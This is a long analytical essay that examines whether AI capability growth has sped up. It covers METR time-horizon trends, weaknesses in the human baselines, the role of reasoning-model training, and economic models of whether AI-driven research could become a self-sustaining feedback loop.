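### Errors in the human times

Few of the long tasks have human baselines. Leaving aside the very short tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks in TH1.1 for which METR measured human times. These are 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (16%) and 91 of the 131 shorter ones (about 70%). People who know the field estimated the remaining times.

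Barry found that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. He expects the longest times in the set to be too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One attempt to correct for this noise reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. Barry stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

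Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, argued in a January note for METR (2026) that even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the long-run doubling time. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, and a fourfold error at one end changes that total by only two. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the acceleration in 2025 is more sensitive to such errors because it depends on the long tasks, most of which lack baselines. The time horizon doubled six times from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, so an error of two doublings would be a third of that growth.

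METR treats the time humans need for each task as exact, although it may come from only one or two people, or be an estimate if nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with these times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Allowing for the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

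The check needs independent confirmation because it is a forum post by a single author who says that AI wrote practically all the code, though the code is public. Errors that affect all task lengths alike cancel out of the doubling time, so it is unsurprising that they had little effect. It is more useful to know that random errors and failed attempts, which need not cancel out, did not change the doubling time much either.

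ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would bias the slope, and has asked METR for the data. If the engineers timed on the long tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the short ones, the listed times for long tasks would be half what they should be for comparison with the short ones. Strong models' horizons would then be too low, and progress would be faster than METR reports. Correcting this would add one doubling between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 and shorten the doubling time from 93 days to 80. This bias therefore could not explain the speed-up, though it could make it look smaller than it is.

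The absolute figures depend heavily on which people AI is compared with. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a horizon as the task length at which human and AI performance intersect. According to a discussion of the post, if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this definition would be just 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level would still move only from early to late 2026.

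### Objections to the level and to the slope

METR's best-known critics mostly dispute the level of the horizon, meaning the number of minutes or hours assigned to a model. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considers closer to real work. He also objects that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only around three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. But the pay also included bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully, so its net effect on the times is unclear.

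None of these objections directly concerns how fast task horizons grow, and Witkin himself notes that METR finds similar rates of improvement at 80% and 50% success. Kwa and colleagues also found similar, though noisier, trends on subsets of their tasks.

Contamination is a more serious objection to the slope, because newer models may have seen solutions that were not online when older models were trained. Witkin estimates that about a third of the task families he could identify in TH1 have public solutions. Barry counts 34 public tasks among the 228 in TH1.1, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. Memorised solutions therefore do not seem to explain much of the trend, though Claude Opus 4.6 is a notable exception.

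METR's defenders also note that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin replied, in a comment published by Transformer, that those benchmarks share METR's faults, since many use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long humans take, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. If so, several benchmarks could agree and still all exaggerate progress.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis go further, calling the vertical axis arbitrary in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They argue that GPT-4's horizon could be 30 seconds with one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks and 20 minutes with another. Nguyen and Fithian's flat range partly supports them, since GPT-4's horizon falls within that range, where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty.

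Still, the slope need not be arbitrary just because the starting level is. When METR changed or replaced a large part of its test, the two GPT-4 horizons fell by factors of about 1.5 and 2.4, far less than the 40-fold range that Marcus and Davis think possible. This evidence is limited because METR kept to the same broad kinds of work, and the level varies much more between different kinds. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks.

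A year later, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is too low for reliable use and that no exponential lasts forever. He also suggested that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and checking software rather than from larger models. If so, the improvement is real, and the disagreement is about its cause.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying progress has sped up requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Better data would not solve this problem. A different vertical axis could straighten METR's line. The claim of a speed-up is therefore stronger for the quantity METR plots, human working time on a particular kind of task, than for capability in general.

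There is also some direct evidence that horizons grow more slowly outside the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Data from those months can't be used to test what happened in 2024.

### How much of the speed-up the test can explain

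The analysis choices that lower the estimated horizons of the newest models also lengthen the doubling time. The table shows by how much, giving the doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.6 from two starting points. The last row uses Barry's lowest estimate, which leaves out the public tasks, adjusts for noise in the human times and allows for occasional failures on easy tasks.

| Horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | From GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 min) | From GPT-4o, May 2024 (5 min) |
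|---|---|---|
| 12 hours: METR's estimate | 138 days | 88 days |
| 7 h 11 min: private tasks only | 153 days | 98 days |
| 5 h 9 min: Barry's lowest estimate | 164 days | 106 days |

Measured from GPT-4o, even Barry's lowest estimate gives a doubling time not much more than half the long-run 196 days. If GPT-4o's horizon was 10 minutes, the top of METR's interval, the doubling time rises to 128 days. The evidence for a shorter doubling time is weaker when measured from the first GPT-4. Barry's lowest estimate then raises the doubling time from 138 days nearly halfway to 196, and the remaining difference is small enough for other errors to matter.

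An error in the human times could remove the speed-up entirely, but it would have to be large and affect long tasks more than short ones. If growth from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 actually followed the 196-day trend, the listed times for long tasks would have to be 2.8 times too long relative to those for tasks lasting a few minutes. For growth since GPT-4o, they would have to be nearly nine times too long. METR timed so few long tasks that a 2.8-fold error is conceivable, but a nearly ninefold error is hard to believe. The 80% horizon has also grown at a similar pace, although it depends on shorter tasks.

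The choice of tasks and scoring can therefore explain the difference between a doubling time of three months and one of four months or somewhat more. It probably cannot explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the long-run trend. It is even less relevant to the speed-up inside Anthropic that METR dates to October 2025, because METR measured that mainly with the AECI, not with time horizons.

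None of these re-analyses can correct for leaving out work that a program cannot score. Kwa acknowledges that anything a program can score can also serve as training material. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Models may have improved faster at this kind of work since 2024 without improving faster at work that is harder to score.

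## Whether reasoning-model training explains the 2024 speed-up

Frontier companies relied much more on reinforcement learning from 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September that year. If the new training caused the faster growth in time horizons, that growth is not in itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

### How the training could lengthen horizons

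On a coding task, reinforcement learning rewards habits such as running the tests, noticing that a change has broken something and trying another approach. These habits matter most on long tasks, where there are more chances to go wrong.

If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is sⁿ. This falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln s, which is about 69 steps when s is 99% and 138 when s is 99.5%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon, as does learning to fix half of the mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that success probabilities may multiply across steps in this way when the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty. A single mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, but a modest gain in reliability could still lengthen horizons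 a lot.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training, because they can plan, check and start again before committing to an answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord analysed benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. He thinks companies could afford such increases in reinforcement-learning compute only because they started from a very low base.

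### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most direct test of the reasoning-model explanation. The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning coding problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Another, the "reasoning split", fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, allowing both a jump and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at the date that best fit the data. The other five were a logarithmically steepening line, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, all of which allow progress to keep accelerating.

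A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It fitted the curves to the earliest models, starting with at least four or five data points, measured their errors on later models, then added the next data point and repeated the process. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

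Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the steepening curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Separating the models also relies on hindsight, since nobody forecasting in early 2024 would have known to put the later models on their own line.

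WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. WeirdML is scored automatically, so having tasks that are easy to check does not seem to be enough to produce a speed-up. The faster progress elsewhere may depend partly on letting models work at length with tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

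The study cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because over the same few months companies also increased inference compute and began releasing models that write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes and also closely tracks release date. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI counted every model released after 27 February 2025 as a reasoning model. If AI assistance had sped up research from 2025, that would also have made the trend line for reasoning models steeper.

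Both reasoning and non-reasoning models came out between September 2024 and February 2025, which allows a fairer comparison. On the trend lines fitted in the update, reasoning models were 4.7 ECI points ahead at the start of that period and 8.3 points ahead at the end. Even the smaller gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Many of the same companies released both kinds, so their developers presumably had similar help from AI, and much of the gap probably came from the new methods rather than from that help.

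### Evidence from other measures

Epoch AI had already found a speed-up in the ECI using a simpler method. It fitted two connected line segments to the 17 models that set a record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rose on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of nearly 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch resampled the data, two segments beat a single line 80–90% of the time, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised extra parameters. On METR's horizons, Epoch found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

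The ECI is not fully independent evidence. Lewis notes that people design benchmarks largely in response to the models they want to test. The index also includes many coding and mathematics benchmarks. It can confirm that the speed-up is not peculiar to METR's tasks, but both measures could still favour the skills that reinforcement learning improves most.

In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks to see whether horizons grow as fast outside its own test. It ran hardly any new experiments, and for most benchmarks it combined published scores with measured or estimated human times and fitted the same kind of success curve. Some benchmarks had only an overall score for each model, so METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. That assumption can distort the growth rate. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, growth looked faster under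 this assumption than it did in the more detailed data.

| Kind of task | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | similar, from horizons 40–100 times shorter |
| Tesla's self-driving | about 20 months |

METR's software tasks were in the middle of the domains compared, and growth was not clearly slowing in any domain. Computer-use tasks were about two years behind the software and reasoning tasks. METR found no useful horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos were hardly more difficult for models.

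Self-driving grew the slowest and was the only measure that did not come from a benchmark. This fits the reasoning-model explanation, but it is weak evidence because it is only one case and a car is a very different system from a language model. METR also warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. People may also build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon.

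Cybersecurity provides a separate set of tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

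These figures cannot show a change in 2024, because the 4.7-month trend begins with the reasoning models. But they show fast growth continuing on tasks that METR did not choose. The newest results are hard to interpret because only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

### Whether the faster pace is temporary

A new training method could cause a one-off jump in time horizons, a temporarily faster growth rate or a permanently faster one. Suppose horizons had been doubling every seven months. If they jump fourfold and then return to the old rate, they stay 14 months ahead of the old trend. If they instead double every four months for two years before returning to the old rate, they stay about six times as long as they would have been. If the four-month doubling time is permanent, the lead keeps growing.

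All three can look the same on a chart with few models, but they differ in what they imply about future progress and about whether AI is speeding up its own development. A single method invented by people could easily produce a jump or a temporary boost. A strong feedback loop should keep making the slope steeper, unless research gets harder fast enough to cancel the gain.

A one-time jump in scores cannot by itself explain the speed-up in the ECI, because reasoning models have also improved at a faster rate. In the September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Their scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Using Naam's rough conversion of five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, those rates correspond to doubling times of about four months and ten months.

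The argument that the boost is temporary depends on how companies divide their computing power. Suppose a company's total training compute quadruples every year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If reinforcement-learning compute grows 40-fold a year, its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on it can grow only fourfold a year, like the total. One forecast made after METR's January 2026 update, based on similar reasoning, was that growth would slow in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month trend in 2027. Ord's estimates also suggest a temporary boost, because he finds that reinforcement learning needs huge increases in compute for each further gain.

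Some companies may have used up much of this room in 2025. In the notes to its earlier ECI analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, it estimates between 10% and 100%, basing the upper figure on a launch slide. If the slide was accurate, xAI could no longer expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute.

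Growth in the ECI record had not slowed by June 2026. From o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, the record rose by 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it rose by 14.9 points a year. METR's horizon estimate from November, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, does not suggest a slowdown either, and AISI's latest cyber results were above trend.

These figures also don't clearly show a further speed-up, since a straight line fits the whole period well. Splitting the series at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 gives growth of about 13 points a year before and 18 after, which looks like an acceleration at the same time that METR places one inside Anthropic. But GPT-5 Pro scored barely higher than GPT-5 and about two points below the fitted line, so measuring from it exaggerates the later growth.

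The forecast could still come true in 2027. If it does not, reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, perhaps because total compute kept rising quickly or companies found better training tasks. Alternatively, AI-assisted research may have made up for the fading boost. I don't think we can tell from the trend lines which explanation is right, because both would produce a steady slope.

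### The cost of running agents

Horizons could also grow because people spend more on each attempt. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's chart omits costs. If an agent's tasks become three times as long each year and its cost per task also triples, it stays equally competitive with people, who also charge more for longer work. If its costs grow faster than that, some of the progress comes from spending more per hour of equivalent human work. Ord found moderate evidence that this hourly cost was rising exponentially for frontier agents.

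A reply published by Redwood Research reached the opposite conclusion by looking at the ratio of the AI's cost to a person's cost for the same task. At a model's 50% horizon, the ratio had not increased from one frontier model to the next, and among the tasks that models completed, it was no higher for longer ones. When the reply counted only work that the AI did for at most 1/32 of a person's cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. For a five-hour task and a person paid $100 an hour, that limit is about $16.

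A limit of this kind lets the AI spend more on longer tasks, so results under it do not show that horizons would have grown as fast on a fixed budget. AISI's cybersecurity results come closer to testing this, because every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on every task. The 80% horizon still doubled every 4.7 months. AISI says the limit understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain the most from larger budgets. Better use of a fixed budget therefore accounts for a good deal of the growth, at least in cybersecurity.

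In September 2025, Rein said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR had been allowing recent models about 8 million tokens. He thought that on long tasks this cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert, but he expected costs to matter more as tasks got longer.

In a response to Ord, Epoch AI argues that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to let a model do more steps in each pass through the network. A newly possible task can therefore be expensive to run, but the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. Reasoning models probably achieve longer horizons partly by working longer at answer time. The evidence does not suggest that a rising cost relative to people explains the shorter doubling time.

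### The order of events

Epoch AI's best estimate is that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval for that date ends on 19 August, still before the first reasoning models. At first sight, this rules them out as the cause.

The date is less informative than it seems because Epoch required the two segments to meet, so its fit could not show a jump. If capability jumped in September 2024, a continuous line would have to steepen before then to reach the higher scores that followed. In Epoch AI's later update, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, but the reasoning line, if extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February. A continuous fit could therefore put the bend months too early even if nothing had changed before September. Epoch's October date for the bend in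 METR's horizons fits the arrival of reasoning models much better.

Individual models' scores are stronger evidence that something changed before September. The table uses horizons from METR's original tasks and ECI scores from Epoch's September 2026 data.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | 50% horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5.4 min | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 6.4 min | 126.5 |
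| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | No | 6.6 min | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 min | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 min | 135.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 30 min | 134.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 min | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | not listed | 137.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months before o1-preview and had a horizon nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Its October version had a longer horizon than o1-preview. Part of the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet may reflect how little task difficulty changes between 2 and 30 minutes, since the ECI rose by only 2.4 points between those two models. METR's intervals for the two models' horizons also overlap.

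Non-reasoning models sped up on the ECI too. Their best score rose by just 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year after it. Their average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, only about 1.3 times the gain of non-reasoning models in the year after Claude 3 Opus and much less than the two- to threefold difference in Epoch's study. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the small gain in the first year may be partly noise.

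Rein's account of the first version of METR's chart also suggests that growth was fast before reasoning models were common. He told AXRP that a colleague drew it in December 2024 using only that year's models, and that it showed a doubling time of four months. METR later added older models and got the seven-month trend. The four-month rate predicted the time horizons of 2025 models much better than the seven-month rate.

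If "reasoning models" means only models that write out long reasoning, they therefore cannot account for the whole speed-up. Some of the growth in 2024 was probably recovery from the lull after GPT-4. Companies may also have used more reinforcement learning in models that Epoch counts as non-reasoning, in which case the new training had an effect before September.

AI-assisted research is a much less likely cause of the change in 2024. All the models available that spring, and the earlier ones developers could have used to build them, had horizons of under ten minutes. Even if AI had instantly completed every research task that takes a person up to ten minutes, those tasks would have had to fill 46% of researchers' time to raise research output 1.85-fold, the size of the increase in Epoch's ECI trend. Models actually failed about half the time on tasks of that length, and faster research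 labour would not have supplied more chips.

A chatbot can be useful without finishing a task on its own, so short horizons do not rule out some benefit, but they do make a near-doubling of progress less plausible.

The same reasoning is much weaker evidence against a feedback effect in later years. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, long enough for it to take over substantial pieces of an experiment. AI could have helped sustain the faster trend in 2026 even if it contributed little to its start.

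## What economic models say a feedback loop requires

Even if AI agents now do a good deal of research work, progress will not necessarily become self-reinforcing, because research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, and AI's help may only offset that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) works out how strong the help would have to be to create a feedback loop, starting from a model that economists use to explain technological progress in general.

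### Building the model

The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by that factor.

In the simplest version, AI does no research. The improvement in a year, written Ȧ, depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on the algorithms that already exist:

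Ȧ = f(L, A)

Existing algorithms can make further progress easier, by giving researchers more to build on, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. The elasticity of yearly gains (Ȧ) to the quality of existing algorithms (A), ε(Ȧ, A), measures the net effect. If it is 0.5, algorithms that are 1% better lead to yearly gains that are 0.5% larger. The gains grow more slowly than A, so progress slows in percentage terms unless the company adds researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below one, and steady progress has required more and more research.

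The next version adds AI capability, C, as a research input. Capability itself depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, T:

C = g(A, T)

Ȧ = f(L, A, C)

Better algorithms now also speed up research by making AI more capable. To find the strength of this loop, multiply the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.6%, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total elasticity is

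E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

Acceleration is self-sustaining if E is greater than one, because A then grows faster the higher it gets, even with labour and training compute constant. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E − 1) if the elasticities stay the same, which gives these examples:

| Total elasticity E | Change in growth rate each time A doubles | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no AI loop) | falls by 29% | slows quickly |
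| 0.8 (AI loop adds 0.3) | falls by 13% | slows less quickly |
| 1 | none | steady exponential |
| 1.2 (AI loop adds 0.7) | rises by 15% | self-sustaining acceleration |

With E at 0.8, AI is speeding up its own development, but progress would still fade if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They have not stopped, so the observed trend can hold steady or even steepen while E is below one.

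Full automation does not guarantee a value above one either. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. In this model, an explosion follows only if each improvement, on balance, makes the next one easier to get.

### How strong the loop seems to be

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI labour into one quantity, research effort (R). The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

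return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is one.

The calibration measures capability with the ECI and treats each extra point as the same proportional gain. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying effective training compute by any factor raises the ECI by about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and gaining one point requires improving efficiency by about 15%.

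The feedback loop therefore sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least about 15%. The extra research then produces algorithms that are about 15% better, which is enough to gain another point.

Each ECI point is estimated to raise engineers' productivity by about 9%. Studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

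The gap between the required and estimated productivity gains looks larger over a year. At 15 ECI points a year, roughly the recent pace, the required gain of 15% per point compounds to about 8.1x a year, while the estimated 9% compounds to about 3.6x. By Naam's rough conversion, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, so research productivity would have to double each time the horizon doubles. The estimate implies that it rises about 1.5x.

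### How much weight the calibration can bear

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and consider the fourfold uplift very likely too high. The uplift is the weakest part of the calibration. Engineers reported it about their own work in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. Controlled experiments on uplift have had more mixed results.

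Research effort also grows less than fourfold when engineers become four times as productive, because much of it is compute. One estimate in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the elasticity of research effort to labour equals labour's share of spending, as the paper's method assumes, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is only about 3% per point.

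Companies' spending on running AI for research offers another way to estimate the same number. In the paper's model, the effect of one more ECI point on research effort equals this spending's share of the research budget, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 that reflects how far better models can replace more copies. Even with a factor of 0.3, running AI would have to take up half the research budget to reach the 15% threshold. Companies do not publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be modest if it started very small.

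The public trend also suggests that 9% is too high. If AI had multiplied research effort by 3.6 a year on top of the usual growth in staff and chips, algorithms should have begun to improve much faster. At the paper's values, this would eventually add about eight ECI points a year to the rate of improvement. The public record rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, although some of the effect might take time to appear.

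However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity rose by only 40% over the first ten points and then from 1.4x to 4x over the last six, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The paper expects later points to have larger effects, as they surely did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

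The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in the paper, which covers every stage of training, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But tenfold growth fits poorly with the rest of the calibration, because combined with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, it would imply a gain of about 24 ECI points a year. If research effort has also been growing tenfold a year, because companies run far more AI, the return is about 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 32%.

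Most of these corrections make the loop look weaker, so the paper's conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining seems more likely right than wrong. But the calibration cannot establish how far below the threshold AI development is or how quickly the gap is closing.

### Bottlenecks

The elasticities can also change as AI improves, because the better AI gets at one part of research, the more the other parts limit the overall pace. If a project takes five days of coding and five days of waiting for an experiment to run, making the coding ten times as fast shortens the project from ten days to 5.5, and researchers can finish 1.8 times as many projects in the same time. Another tenfold gain in coding speed shortens it to 5.05 days, which lets them finish only 9% more.

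People could still limit the pace of research if AI can do most research tasks but lacks, for example, the judgement to choose promising questions. Filan suggested to Rein on the AXRP podcast that if self-improvement requires five skills, there is a huge difference between AI having four of them and having all five.

Even the best researchers need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra labour can replace experiment compute by looking at how companies respond to changes in the relative price of the two, but the results were inconclusive.

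Data is another possible limit. If most algorithmic progress consists of better data, as some researchers argue, more research labour helps only as long as better data can still be found or made. Filtering the text used in pre-training looks like a one-time gain. Tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in large numbers, and AI can help write them.

Training compute may limit progress in a less obvious way, because recent algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. An extreme version is C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If chips became scarce,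 researchers or an AI might look for other methods.

These limits could turn a self-sustaining acceleration into what the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training requires two procedures, each initially using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that procedure's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. The acceleration would then stop unless AI learned to improve the other procedure as well.

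AI seems likely to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is therefore more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, better AI would speed up algorithmic research, mathematics and software much more than other work. Because METR's tasks are easy to check, this could speed up the doubling of METR's time horizons more than it speeds up AI progress in general.

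### The loop through revenue

So far the model has treated compute as fixed. In practice, better AI models bring in revenue and investment, and companies spend the money on chips, which they use to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this is evidently already happening within individual companies. This feedback loop would work even if AI did no research.

In the paper's fuller condition, the strengths of the research loop and the money loops add up, so together they can exceed one when neither does alone. The paper leaves calibrating this version to later work, but its figures allow a crude estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If all of that growth came from better models, which improve by 15 ECI points a year, each point would raise revenue by about 7.6%. If spending on training compute rose in proportion, this loop would have a strength of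 about 0.48. The research loop, at 9% per point, has a strength of about 0.56. The total is 1.04, just over the threshold of one, before counting the extra chips for experiments.

Both numbers are probably too high. Revenue also grows because more customers adopt existing models, and investors rather than customers pay for most of the spending. The money loop is also slower, since companies need power and buildings before they can use more chips, and investment cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Still, the sum shows that progress might sustain its own acceleration even if the research loop is well below the threshold.

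If horizons grew faster because good models attracted money for larger training runs, that would be a feedback loop, but not evidence that AI is doing the research.

### Fast growth without self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a different model. It works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χ × a / σ

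Here a is how much a small rise in capability could increase research productivity, and χ is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment. The term σ is how much harder the same rise makes further research. If a gain in capability could raise productivity by 20%, half of that increase survives, and research gets 8% harder, R_AI is 1.25. Each improvement then eventually leads to another about 1.25 times as large.

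The formula does not include the overall pace of research. If two companies have the same R_AI but one has twice the staff and chips, that company may advance twice as fast without being any closer to a self-amplifying loop. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of such a loop.

Shortening doubling times are not necessary for a feedback loop, because a loop just above the threshold works slowly. Suppose R_AI is 1.1, an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, and a year's progress makes further research about 40% less productive. By Burtsev's formula, the lead from an extra improvement then grows by only about 4% a year and takes nearly 18 years to double, which is too slow for any benchmark to detect.

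A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R_AI never reaches one, but feedback shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21. Burtsev chose the values for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

Companies also learn from one another through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose three companies each have an R_AI of 0.6 on their own and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. The combined figure for each is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. Improvements would then amplify across the industry even though no company could sustain the process alone, and a measurement inside one company could miss this.

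### Shorter doubling times and the time around the loop

Many models of self-improvement assume that capability, A, rises at a rate of kA^r. When r is greater than one, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026) calls this singular growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Nobody expects capability to become infinite, so the question is whether progress would follow such a curve for long enough to matter.

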